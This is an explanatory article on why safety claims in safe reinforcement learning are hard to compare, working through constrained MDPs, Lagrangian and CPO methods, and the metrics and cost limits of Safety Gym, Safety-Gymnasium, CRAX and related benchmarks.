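# Comparing Safety Claims Across Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks and Driving Simulators

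## What a safety claim in reinforcement learning depends on

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earned higher rewards. Safe reinforcement learning also tries to limit harm, such as collisions, falls or damage to equipment. Researchers do most of this work in simulators. A typical paper introduces a new algorithm, compares it with a few older ones, and reports that the new one crashed or broke a safety limit less often.

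Such reports are hard to compare. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei complained that papers used different simulated tasks and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to tell which research directions were promising. A small example, built from its parts, helps show why this matters.

### One car at one junction

In a simulated left turn across oncoming traffic, the agent is the program that controls the car. The environment is the simulated task, including the road, the physics, the other vehicles, and the rules that assign reward. The agent receives an observation (the car's speed and the distance to nearby vehicles) and picks an action (steering and acceleration) ten times a second. The policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. In current work it is usually a neural network that outputs probabilities over actions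 rather than one fixed choice.

Suppose the designer awards 0.1 points for each metre of progress along a 200-metre route and 10 points for reaching the end, and deducts 0.5 points for each second the car stands still. An episode is one attempt, which finishes when the car reaches the end of the route, crashes or runs out of time. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode. A car that completes the turn without stopping earns 20 + 10 = 30, and a car that waits 12 seconds for a gap earns 30 − 6 = 24.

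Training begins with random network weights. The algorithm runs many episodes, adjusts the weights to make actions with good consequences more likely, and repeats, often for millions of time steps. The traffic and the sampling of actions are also random. A training seed is the number that fixes all this randomness for one run. A policy trained with one seed may drive noticeably worse than a policy trained with another, even though the algorithm is the same.

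### Cost as a separate signal

This reward does not account for near misses. The designer could add a second signal, called the cost, which is 1 for every time step the car spends within two metres of another vehicle and 0 otherwise. Suppose the car can learn two ways of turning. The fast turn squeezes through the first gap and has a return of 30 and a cost of 40, which means the car spends four seconds too close to another vehicle. The patient turn has a return of 24 and a cost of 10.

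The simplest way to use the cost is to multiply it by a weight w and subtract the result from the reward. The fast turn then scores 30 − 40w and the patient turn 24 − 10w, so the patient turn scores higher only if w is above 0.2. This threshold is easy to calculate in a toy example, but nobody knows it beforehand in a real task. Ray and colleagues pointed out that an agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may be unable to learn anything if it is too severe.

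So most of the field states the limit directly, as a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). A Markov decision process is the formal description of an environment: its states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward. A CMDP adds a cost and a cost limit d. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π, and J_C(π) for its expected cumulative cost, that is, the average over episodes of the summed cost. The problem is then:

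maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robot tasks, describes this expected-cost form as the most widely adopted in safe reinforcement learning. Theoretical definitions usually discount costs, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t for some factor γ just below 1, so that later events count for less. Experiments often report the undiscounted sum instead. *CRAX* defines the problem with discounting but reports undiscounted totals.

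### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method keeps the penalty weight, but the algorithm adjusts it. The weight, written λ and called the multiplier, rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and average the episode costs, which gives an estimate of J_C.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where η is a small step size. The max keeps λ from turning negative, since a negative weight would reward unsafe steps.
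3. Update the policy so as to increase J_R − λJ_C.
4. Repeat.

In the junction example, let d = 25 and η = 0.01, and assume for simplicity that the policy always switches fully to whichever turn scores better. At λ = 0 the car takes the fast turn, at a cost of 40, which is 15 over the limit, so λ rises to 0.15. That is still below the tipping point of 0.2, so the cost stays at 40 and λ rises to 0.30. The patient turn now scores better, and the cost drops to 10. That is 15 under the limit, so λ falls back to 0.15, the fast turn returns, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The average cost settles at 25, but no policy in the cycle has that cost. A researcher would report a cost of 10 or 40, depending on which update the run stopped at.

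Real policies change gradually, which reduces the swings but doesn't remove them. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, saw cost oscillate or overshoot in most of the robot tasks they tried. A larger η shrank the swings, but beyond a point it also lowered the return, because the multiplier λ jumped between extremes. They also noted that multiplying all rewards by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the required λ by the same constant. Making rewards ten times larger had the same effect on training as dividing the controller's settings by ten. An arbitrary choice of reward scale can therefore affect how safe a Lagrangian method looks.

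### The algorithms that papers compare

Six methods come up repeatedly. The first two have no cost term, and papers often use them as unconstrained baselines.

- TRPO, from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* by Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), increases the estimated return at each update but caps the average change in the policy. It measures that change by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.
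- PPO, from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), pursues the same aim more cheaply. Its objective gives no further credit once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction, for instance 20%, from its old value.
- CPO, from *Constrained Policy Optimization* by Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), takes the TRPO update and adds a condition: the estimated cost after the update must not exceed d.
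- PID-Lagrangian, the method of Stooke and colleagues, changes only the rule for λ. The multiplier responds to the current excess cost and to how fast cost is rising, as well as to the accumulated excess.
- FOCOPS, from *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* by Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), first works out the best update that respects the cost limit, without asking whether the network can represent it, and then fits the network to that target. It needs only gradients, where CPO needs second derivatives.
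- P3O, from *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), adds to the PPO objective a penalty that is zero unless the estimated cost exceeds d.

PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add the multiplier described above to PPO and TRPO. The FOCOPS paper reported better results for FOCOPS than for CPO, and the P3O paper then reported better results for P3O than for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS. Each result may well hold for the tasks tested, but together they don't establish a general ranking. Tomilin and colleagues found that none of the seven safe algorithms they ran dominated across tasks.

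### Safe when, and how often

"Safe" can describe the finished policy or the whole of training. In the junction run above, a paper could accurately report the patient policy's cost of 10, although the car had driven at a cost of 40 for at least half of the updates. If the car trained in a simulator, nobody was hurt and only the finished policy matters. If it was learning on a real road, the training record matters too, and Ray and colleagues argued for reporting it as a cost rate, which is total cost during training divided by total time steps. They also doubted that methods like PPO, which learn only from fresh experience, could get that rate very low, because such methods must keep having unsafe events to learn about them.

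Some algorithms come with promises about training. Proofs that Lagrangian methods converge to a policy within the limit have assumed that λ changes more slowly than the policy, which, as Stooke and colleagues remarked, leaves room for many violations before the penalty takes full effect. CPO aims to stay near the limit at every update. Achiam and colleagues proved that the expected discounted cost after an update is at most

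d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the cap on policy change and ε is the largest shift in expected future cost, over all states, that the new policy's next action can cause. Put in γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01 as an illustration, and the second term is about 1,400 times ε. An ε of only 0.1 then allows an excess of 140. But a cost of 0 or 1 per step can never add up to more than 100 under this discounting, so the bound excludes nothing. For numbers like these, whether CPO keeps to its limit is a question for experiments. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts from a far stricter demand, that the constraints hold with probability one even during training.

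The other ambiguity is in the word "expected". In the junction example with d = 25, the best policy the CMDP allows takes the fast turn half the time and the patient turn half the time, at random. Its expected cost is (40 + 10)/2 = 25, exactly at the limit, and its expected return is 27. This policy is safe by the CMDP's definition, even though its violation rate, the share of episodes whose cost exceeds the limit, is 50%.

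*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) makes the same point with an even simpler task. At each step the agent goes left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or goes right, which brings neither and ends the episode. If expected damage may not exceed c, the best policy goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at each step. For c = 5 that probability is 5/6. One episode in six then has no damage, while about a third have more than 5 units and about 13% have more than 10. If damage may not exceed 5 units in any episode, the best policy goes left five times and then right.

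Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven ways to write the safety requirement. Besides the expected total, the main alternatives are:

- a cap on the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state;
- a total that must stay under the limit in every episode, with probability one;
- a limit on every single time step, which may change as the episode goes on, as a speed limit does along a road.

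The second of these would rule out the coin flip. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the first, requiring the system to stay in a safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a tolerated risk (unrelated to the δ in CPO).

A smaller expected-cost limit gives a stronger guarantee about single episodes. The probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect the formulations. A limit of 0.05 therefore guarantees that at most 5% of episodes contain an unsafe step. A limit of 25 puts no useful bound on that percentage, since a probability can never exceed 1 anyway. It does guarantee that at most a quarter of episodes have a cost of 100 or more, because otherwise the average would exceed 25.

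### What "safer" leaves unstated

"Method A is safer than method B" is short for a much longer sentence, and each of the following belongs in it.

- The environment. Denser traffic makes the same left turn harder, and it need not make it equally harder for every algorithm. CPO did well on the tasks in its own paper, yet on Safety Gym, a later suite of robot tasks, Ray and colleagues found that it missed the limit almost everywhere while Lagrangian methods mostly kept to it.
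- The reward. If waiting costs two points a second instead of half a point, the patient turn earns 6 rather than 24, and the pull towards the first gap is much stronger.
- The cost. A designer who counts only physical contact makes the fast turn free of cost as long as the car gets through.
- The cost limit. At d = 25 the fast turn fails. At d = 50 it passes, and wins on return.
- The baseline and its tuning. A baseline is the existing algorithm that serves as the comparison, and it comes with hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that the researcher chooses. A team that spends weeks on its own method's settings and takes the baseline's from a default file has compared effort along with method.
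- The training budget. A slow learner can look poor after one million steps and good after ten million.
- The training seeds: how many, and whether the paper reports all of them or the best.
- The test scenarios. A scenario is one concrete road layout and traffic situation. A held-out scenario is one that training never used, and a policy can do well on familiar junctions and badly on new ones.
- The metric. Mean cost, violation rate and collision rate can each put a different method first. A collision rate also needs a stated exposure, such as episodes or kilometres.

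The choice of which episodes to average over can change which algorithm comes out ahead. The PPO paper shows this for reward, and the same logic applies to safety. Schulman and colleagues ran PPO, an older algorithm called ACER, and A2C on 49 Atari games. By average reward over all of training, PPO won 30 games and ACER 18. By average reward over the last 100 episodes of the same runs, ACER won 28 and PPO 19.

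### Two papers that cannot settle it

Suppose one paper reports that method A cuts collisions from 20% of episodes to 10% on one benchmark, and another reports that method B cuts them from 5% to 3% on a different benchmark. These results don't show which method is safer, because neither method was tested on the other's benchmark. Without those tests, a reader can't choose A because it removed half of the collisions where B removed two fifths, or choose B because its final rate is less than a third of A's.

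| | First paper's environment | Second paper's environment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 5% |
| Method A | 10% | not tested |
| Method B | not tested | 3% |

The published figures are consistent with A being safer in both environments, B being safer in both, or each being safer in the environment where it was tested. For example, if the missing tests gave 2% for A in the second environment and 14% for B in the first, A would be safer in both. If they gave 4% for A and 7% for B, B would be safer in both.

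If both papers used PPO as their baseline, the same algorithm crashed four times as often in the first paper as in the second. That difference of 15 percentage points is larger than either method's improvement, and neither A nor B caused it. Heavier traffic or poor tuning in the first paper could explain it. If better tuning alone would have lowered that baseline's crash rate to 11%, method A's contribution shrinks from ten percentage points to one.

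The two final collision rates may not be in the same unit. Suppose the first paper reports a collision in 10% of its one-kilometre episodes, and the second in 3% of its 200-metre episodes. If the risk is the same on every stretch of road, a 3% chance of collision per 200 metres is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%, per kilometre. The second method therefore crashes more often than the first over the same distance, though this comparison still doesn't account for differences in traffic between the two papers.

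## Safety Gym and its rules for comparing algorithms

Running methods A and B in both environments would show which crashes less often there. In 2019, safe reinforcement learning had no standard environments for such a test and no agreed way to score it. Ray and colleagues, then at the AI company OpenAI, noted that some papers plotted cost during training and preferred the method whose curve had fewer or smaller spikes. Other papers counted how many times the agent entered an unsafe state during training. A method with one tall spike and an otherwise clean record could rank below another method on the first criterion but above it on the second.

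OpenAI built Safety Gym to address both problems. It provides simulated robot tasks, each with separate reward and cost signals, and a recommended procedure for comparing algorithms on them. The announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), also suggested that governments might one day use such measurements to write safety standards.

### Robots, tasks and obstacles

Each environment puts one robot in a cluttered arena and gives it one job. The suite has three robots:

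- Point slides around on a flat plane, with one control for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards.
- Car has two separately driven wheels, so it has to coordinate them even to go straight.
- Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and must learn to walk before it can do anything else.

Safety Gym also has three tasks. In Goal, the robot travels to a marked circle, which moves to a new place each time the robot arrives. In Button, it has to touch the highlighted button among several. In Push, it moves a box into a marked circle. The robot earns a reward for completing a task and smaller rewards for getting closer.

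The robot can interact unsafely with five kinds of object. Hazards are patches of ground that it can drive through but shouldn't. Vases are light blocks that it shouldn't touch or move, pillars are fixed obstacles, and gremlins are objects that move quickly. The fifth kind is the wrong buttons in the Button task. By default, the cost is 1 on any time step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

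Every combination of robot and task comes in three levels. Level 0 has no unsafe objects, which lets researchers check whether an algorithm can learn the task at all. Level 1 has some and level 2 has many. That makes 9 unconstrained environments and 18 constrained ones. The level 1 Goal environments contain a vase that the robot can hit without incurring a cost, and the level 1 Push environments contain a pillar like this, so a cost of zero there does not mean that the robot touched nothing.

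Safety Gym randomises the object layout at the start of every episode, so memorising a route is useless. Ray and colleagues were concerned that agents could do well on older benchmarks, such as Atari games, with little or no ability to generalise. But Safety Gym draws its training and test layouts from the same distribution, and the standard suite has no held-out layouts, although users can create their own. A good score shows that a policy can handle new arrangements of familiar obstacles, but it is little evidence of how the policy would handle denser clutter or unfamiliar objects.

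### Three measurements

The procedure tracks three numbers for each training run: the average return per episode, J_R; the average cost per episode, J_C; and the cost rate, ρ, which is the cost per time step over all of training. If episodes last T steps, the average cost of a training episode is within the limit d exactly when ρT ≤ d. With 1,000-step episodes and d = 25, the cost rate must be at most 0.025, which permits 250,000 unsafe steps over 10 million steps of training.

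Ray and colleagues described their choice of cost rate as potentially controversial. They preferred it to total cost because it allows a rough comparison between runs of different lengths, and to measures that count only the cost above the limit because equal amounts of cost usually mean equal amounts of risk. They admitted that a dangerous start can have little effect on the cost rate of a very long run, and that a run that swings between safe and unsafe policies can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

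The car at the junction, which ended up alternating between costs of 40 and 10, shows the second weakness. Its average cost is 25, so it passes when d = 25. For the CRAX benchmark, Tomilin and colleagues chose a measure that detects this problem. They average only the excess over d and divide by d. The alternating car is 15 over the limit half of the time, so it scores 7.5/25 = 0.3, while a car with a steady cost of 25 scores 0. However, a car with a steady cost of 24 and a car with no cost also both score 0, whereas the cost rate would clearly distinguish them.

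### From measurements to a ranking

Ray and colleagues proposed two rules for comparing agents. First, every agent that breaks the cost limit ranks below every agent that keeps to it, whatever their returns. Second, if agents A and B both keep to the limit and trained for the same number of steps, A dominates B when either of these holds:

J_R(A) ≥ J_R(B) and ρ(A) < ρ(B)

J_R(A) > J_R(B) and ρ(A) ≤ ρ(B)

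Algorithm A dominates algorithm B if it is better on return or cost rate and no worse on the other. If A has the higher return and B has the lower cost rate, neither dominates.

Under the first rule, a robot that stands still in a safe spot, with a return of 0 and a cost of 0, ranks above one that completes the task very well at a cost of 26. Such a strict rule is reasonable when the limit comes from a law or an engineering requirement. It is harder to defend when a researcher chose the limit of 25 because it was a convenient number for a simulation.

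Comparing algorithms over many environments needs one more step, because a return of 10 may be excellent in one environment and poor in another. Ray and colleagues divided each result by what unconstrained PPO achieved at the end of training in the same environment:

normalised return = J_R / J_R(PPO)

normalised violation = max(0, J_C − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_C(PPO) − d)

normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ(PPO)

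They then averaged over environments and seeds and applied the same two rules to the averages. Suppose PPO has a return of 20 and a cost of 85 in some environment, another algorithm has a return of 12 and a cost of 40, and the cost limit d is 25. The second algorithm's normalised return is 12/20 = 0.6, and its normalised violation is (40 − 25)/(85 − 25) = 0.25. It has removed three quarters of PPO's excess cost but still fails because its cost is above the limit.

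The max in the numerator stops an algorithm from offsetting a violation in one environment with extra caution in another. It also raises the average violation slightly. If a policy's true cost is exactly 25, one measurement might give 23 and another 27, and only the 27 counts as a violation. Ray and colleagues therefore asked for an average violation of zero or "within noise of zero".

The tiny number in the denominator prevents division by zero, but where PPO already stays within the limit, it turns an excess of a single unit into a score of one million. This problem didn't arise in 2019 because PPO broke the limit in all 18 environments, but it would arise on CRAX, where Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO finished within the limit on two of the eight easiest-level tasks.

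All three scores also depend on how well PPO did. In the six Point environments, TRPO, which is also unconstrained, averaged 1.436 times PPO's return. A constrained algorithm with a normalised return of 1 there has therefore matched PPO, but not the best return available without constraints.

### The 2019 results

Ray and colleagues tested PPO, TRPO, the Lagrangian versions of both, and CPO. They set d = 25 and used 1,000-step episodes. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three seeds in each environment. This took 720 million steps per algorithm per seed, or almost 11 billion for the whole experiment. For groups with less computing power, they recommended a subset of six environments, which needs 150 million steps per seed.

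These are the averages over all 18 environments:

| Algorithm | Normalised return | Normalised violation | Normalised cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

In an environment where PPO exceeds the limit by 60, a violation of 0.026 is about 1.6 over the limit, which could easily be noise, while a violation of 0.593 is about 36 over. So CPO ranks below both Lagrangian methods, even though it kept far more of PPO's return.

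Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian has the higher return and PPO-Lagrangian the lower cost rate. On the recommended subset of six environments, however, TRPO-Lagrangian has both the higher return (0.565 against 0.38) and the lower cost rate (0.322 against 0.323). It therefore dominates under the rule, but the cost rates differ by only 0.001 and were measured with three seeds.

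The averages also hide large differences between robots. CPO's normalised violation was 0.353 with Point, 0.361 with Car and 1.065 with Doggo, so with Doggo it exceeded the limit by more than PPO, which ignores cost. With Point, it matched PPO's return (1.005) at about a third of PPO's excess cost. Some users might consider that a good trade-off, but the first rule doesn't count it in CPO's favour. The Lagrangian methods were safe with Doggo largely because they achieved almost nothing, with normalised returns of 0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian. Ray and colleagues concluded that safe walking needed further research.

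A lower normalised violation doesn't necessarily mean fewer unsafe steps. CPO's was lower on level 2 (0.428) than on level 1 (0.757), although level 2 has many more things to hit. This is probably largely because PPO's cost, which sets the denominator, jumps at level 2, so the same excess becomes a smaller fraction. For example, an algorithm that is 30 over the limit scores 0.5 if PPO is 60 over, and 0.2 if PPO is 150 over.

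### The disagreement with the 2017 paper

CPO's poor showing was a surprise because it contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced the method. Joshua Achiam co-wrote both that paper and the 2019 benchmark. The 2017 paper compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, which is the Lagrangian method under another name. Both used the same kind of policy update, so the comparison method was very similar to TRPO-Lagrangian. The paper found that CPO was generally better at enforcing the limit, without reducing return. OpenAI described the 2019 finding as "overturning a previous result in the field".

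The 2017 experiments by Achiam and colleagues used two simpler tasks, Circle and Gather, in five combinations with a point robot, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In Circle, the robot earns reward for running around a wide circle and incurs a cost of 1 for each step outside a strip narrower than the circle. There are no obstacles, and the edges of the strip never move. In Gather, the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. Gather lasts 15 steps with the point robot.

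CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all five. The Lagrangian baseline usually finished within the limit too, but exceeded it during training. When the ant was learning Circle, for example, cost stayed roughly acceptable until about iteration 350, when the ant learned to run. Cost then spiked before the multiplier could adjust.

CPO's cost rate, which covers the whole of training, was more than twice that of either Lagrangian method. This is evidence against the possibility that both papers are right because CPO is safer during training and Lagrangian methods produce a safer final policy.

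Ray and colleagues blamed CPO's approximations. At each update, CPO uses a batch of recent experience to estimate how a small change in the policy would affect the cost, and it assumes that this effect is linear. If the estimate is wrong, the new policy can exceed the cost limit. They inferred that the Safety Gym environments were harder than those used in earlier tests of CPO.

Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations. They coped better, plausibly because λ keeps growing while the cost stays too high, though neither paper tested this. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, so no correction builds up when it repeats a mistake.

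The comparison comes with two important caveats. The first is that the 2019 version of CPO lacked a component of the original. In most of the 2017 experiments, Achiam and colleagues did not constrain the cost C itself but a larger quantity:

C⁺ = C + αp

Here p is a small neural network's estimate of the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within the next few steps (5 or 20, depending on the robot), and α is a weight, usually 1. With α = 1, a robot heading for the edge with p = 0.3 has 0.3 added to its cost before it crosses. This gives the algorithm an earlier warning and builds in a safety margin, because keeping C⁺ under the limit also keeps C under it. For experiments that used the predictor, the main 2017 plots showed C⁺ rather than the true cost.

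Ray and colleagues left this predictor out. Its effect on the 2017 tasks was modest, since CPO nearly kept to the limit without it. It might have mattered more on the harder tasks, but the 2019 experiment didn't test this.

The second caveat is that Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand until each class of algorithm performed reasonably, and they warned that the results did not show the best that any of them could do. Tuning of the 2017 baseline was also limited, as Achiam and colleagues tried only two step sizes for its multiplier and kept the better one.

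A simple coding error in the 2019 version of CPO is a less likely explanation, because *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared three independently written versions, including OpenAI's, and all three exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks tested. The 2019 result is good evidence that CPO's earlier advantage does not carry over to Safety Gym. It is weaker evidence about CPO with its failure predictor and careful tuning, because Ray and colleagues did not test that combination.

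### What the suite left to its users

Safety Gym supplies a cost for every time step, but Ray and colleagues deliberately left open how to constrain it. They regarded the constraint function, such as the CMDP's expected total cost or the average cost over the worst episodes, as part of the algorithm, and the limit d as a decision for the person designing the system.

The limit of 25 is therefore a setting from one experiment, not part of the benchmark. Two papers can report results on Safety Gym but use different limits.

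Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of object, so a designer could tolerate 20 steps in a hazard and forbid any contact with a gremlin. In their own experiment, Ray and colleagues combined these costs into a single signal that was 1 on any step where something unsafe happened. Two policies could therefore meet the same limit and report the same cost even if one entered hazards and the other hit gremlins.

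### The suites that followed

Researchers have since built several alternatives and extensions:

- Safety-Gymnasium is the direct successor. Ji and colleagues rebuilt the environments because Safety Gym depended on a piece of software that received no updates after 2021, and they added robots, speed-limit tasks, camera images, tasks for several agents and a library of 16 algorithms. They also adjusted Point and Car to reduce shaking, so even the inherited robots don't move exactly as they did before.
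- OmniSafe is a collection of algorithms, not environments. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *OmniSafe*, offered dozens of them as a replacement for the code that OpenAI released with Safety Gym, which had gone without maintenance and relied on an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library.
- safe-control-gym has simpler machines, namely a cart balancing a pole and small drones that move in one or two dimensions. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, included the equations of motion so that classical control methods could compete with reinforcement learning, and they wrote constraints that apply at every time step. A later thesis, *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, uses the suite to test robustness and transfer as well as constraint satisfaction.
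- GUARD extends Safety Gym with drones, robot arms and "ghosts" that chase the robot. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, assembled 72 test set-ups and built every algorithm on TRPO, so that only the safety mechanism differs. They set the target cost to zero.
- Bullet-Safety-Gym, which Sven Gronauer released in 2022, is a smaller suite. Zhao and colleagues described it as limited to navigation tasks and four safe algorithms, one of which is CPO.
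- CRAX runs both the simulation and the training on graphics processors. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks and estimated that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed almost a year. They made the inherited navigation tasks harder, and warned that scores on them are not comparable with published Safety-Gymnasium scores.

Even "normalised cost" means different things in different suites. Suppose the policy in the earlier example, with a cost of 40 and a limit of 25, has an unconstrained PPO or TRPO baseline with a cost of 85.

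| Suite | What the score measures | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | excess cost relative to PPO's excess | (40 − 25) / (85 − 25) | 0.25 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | cost relative to the limit | 40 / 25 | 1.6 |
| GUARD | cost relative to TRPO's cost | 40 / 85 | 0.47 |

A policy exactly at the limit would score 0 under the Safety Gym formula, 1 under the Safety-Gymnasium formula and 25/85, or about 0.29, under the GUARD formula. To tell whether a policy with a normalised cost of 0.47 was safe, a reader needs to know which formula the paper used.

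## How cost and cost limits decide what counts as safe

Before anyone can normalise a cost, a designer must choose which events incur it, and a researcher must choose how much cost a policy may accumulate. Both choices can change which algorithm a paper reports as safe.

### What a limit of 25 permits

With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and 1,000 steps per episode, an agent that is unsafe 2.5% of the time meets a limit of 25. It doesn't matter how the unsafe steps are spread out. A robot has an average cost of 25 whether it touches a hazard for 25 steps in every episode or spends one episode in forty entirely inside a hazard and touches nothing in the other 39.

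The percentage changes with the length of the episode. Tomilin and colleagues use d = 25 for every CRAX task, although the episodes last between 200 and 2,000 steps. If each unsafe step costs 1, the limit works out as follows:

| CRAX task | Steps per episode | Unsafe share allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 200 | 12.5% |
| Lift | 500 | 5% |
| Goal, Circle, Height | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| Push, Pathway, Velocity | 2,000 | 1.25% |

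The robot arm in Reach may therefore spend ten times as large a share of its time unsafe as the robot in Push. If the first failure adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode, an agent can fail in every episode and stay under a limit of 25, so only a limit below 1 has any effect.

### What the cost function counts

CRAX uses several cost formulas. In the list below, D is the distance from the robot to the centre of a hazard, r is the hazard's radius, and the other letters are weights or thresholds that the designer sets.

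- Contact: the cost is c_col for each solid obstacle that the robot touches.
- Proximity: the cost of entering a round patch of ground is c_prox · max(0, 1 − D/r), which rises from 0 at the edge to c_prox at the centre. In a square patch the cost is c_prox everywhere.
- Squared penetration depth: in Pathway, a two-legged robot has to avoid stepping on hazards. Each hazard costs β · max(0, 1 − D/r)², measured at the foot that is deepest inside it. Falling costs extra.
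- Binary: in Velocity, the cost is w on any step where the speed v exceeds a threshold τ, however large the excess.
- Hinge: an alternative for Velocity is w · max(0, v − τ), which grows with the excess. Height uses the same shape to measure how far the robot rises above a low ceiling.

With all weights set to 1, a single step inside a round hazard would cost:

| Robot's position | Binary | Proximity | Squared depth |
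|---|---|---|---|
| Near the edge (D = 0.8r) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Halfway in (D = 0.5r) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| At the centre (D = 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A robot that only grazes the edge can do so for 25 steps per episode under the binary cost, 125 under the proximity cost and 625 under the squared cost, and its total cost per episode would be 25 in each case.

The choice of formula can also reverse a ranking. Suppose robot A exceeds a speed limit by 0.1 m/s for 100 steps, and robot B exceeds it by 1.5 m/s for 20 steps. With w = 1, the binary cost is 100 for A and 20 for B, so only B meets a cost limit of 25. The hinge cost is 10 for A and 30 for B, so only A meets it. Contact costs count time and not force, so a robot that hits a pillar at full speed and bounces off after one step has a lower cost than a robot that leans on the pillar for 30 steps.

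The weights also affect how strict the limit is. Doubling every cost while keeping d at 25 is the same as halving d. A similar effect occurs in Lift, where a six-legged robot has to walk with certain feet off the ground. The cost is β for each restricted foot that touches the floor. Level 1 restricts two feet and level 3 restricts four, but the limit stays at 25, so a robot with all its restricted feet down reaches the limit twice as fast at level 3.

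### How a hard cut-off ranks methods

In CRAX's summary table, the winner on each task is the algorithm with the highest return among those with a cost below 25. These are some of the results for Point Goal at level 1. The CRPO algorithm alternates between updates that raise return and updates that reduce cost.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | no |
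| PPO (unconstrained) | 36.6 | 100.4 | no |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | yes |
| PID-Lagrangian | 34.0 | 24.9 | yes |
| P3O | 33.6 | 25.2 | no |
| CRPO | 33.2 | 24.8 | yes |

FOCOPS had a higher return than even unconstrained PPO, at a quarter of the cost. But its cost exceeded the limit by 0.1, so PPO-Lagrangian won. That gave PPO-Lagrangian two wins at level 1 and FOCOPS one. If FOCOPS's cost had been 0.2 lower, those counts would have been reversed.

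A difference this small can disappear in a rerun. Tomilin and colleagues also trained FOCOPS with the same settings as part of their hyperparameter tests, using three seeds instead of ten. Its cost was 24.8 after 300 million steps in one test and 25.0 after 500 million in another. In the 300-million-step test, FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian both stayed within the cost limit, and FOCOPS would have won with a return of 36.8 to PPO-Lagrangian's 33.9.

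Other algorithms have the same problem as FOCOPS. An algorithm that uses its whole allowance will finish close to the limit of 25, and whether it ends up above or below then depends on noise. All five constrained algorithms in the table finished within 0.2 of the limit. Three passed and two failed, but their costs are not a good reason to call any of them safer than the others.

### Limits that do not bind

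A limit binds when it forces the agent to give up some return. Unconstrained PPO stays within CRAX's limit on only two level 1 tasks, Humanoid Height (at a cost of 20.2) and Walker Pathway (15.0). All seven safe algorithms also met the limit on both. These tasks add 25 percentage points to every algorithm's share of safe results at level 1 without testing whether it can obey a constraint.

A lower cost can make one algorithm look safer than another even when the benchmark counts both as safe. On Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 6.4, less than a third of PPO's, but both were within the limit. PPO-Lagrangian's return was 2,793, against 5,230 for PPO, so it gave up almost half of the return without being any safer by the benchmark's definition.

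That gap is odd because Tomilin and colleagues found that no method exceeded the limit on this task at any point in training. The multiplier λ starts at 0 and rises only when cost is too high, so PPO-Lagrangian should have behaved like PPO. One possible but untested explanation is that the multiplier update in CRAX uses a per-step limit, here 25/1,000 = 0.025. A robot that falls after 200 steps with a cost of 10 is well within the episode limit, but its cost per step is 0.05, twice the per-step limit.

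Whether a cost limit appears to bind also depends on which unconstrained algorithm is tested. SAC, an unconstrained method that reuses old experience, exceeded the limit of 25 on Humanoid Height. PPO may have met the limit there only because it had not learned the riskier behaviour that SAC found. Making the task harder can also push PPO over the limit. When the ceiling drops from 1.30 to 1.15 metres at level 2, PPO's cost rises to 52.1. On Walker Pathway, PPO still meets the limit at level 2, with a cost of 21.8, and exceeds it only at level 3.

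### Tighter and looser limits

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with cost limits of 15 and 35 to see how much the choice of 25 matters. It adapted to each limit, but lowering the limit by 10 reduced return far more than raising the limit by 10 increased it.

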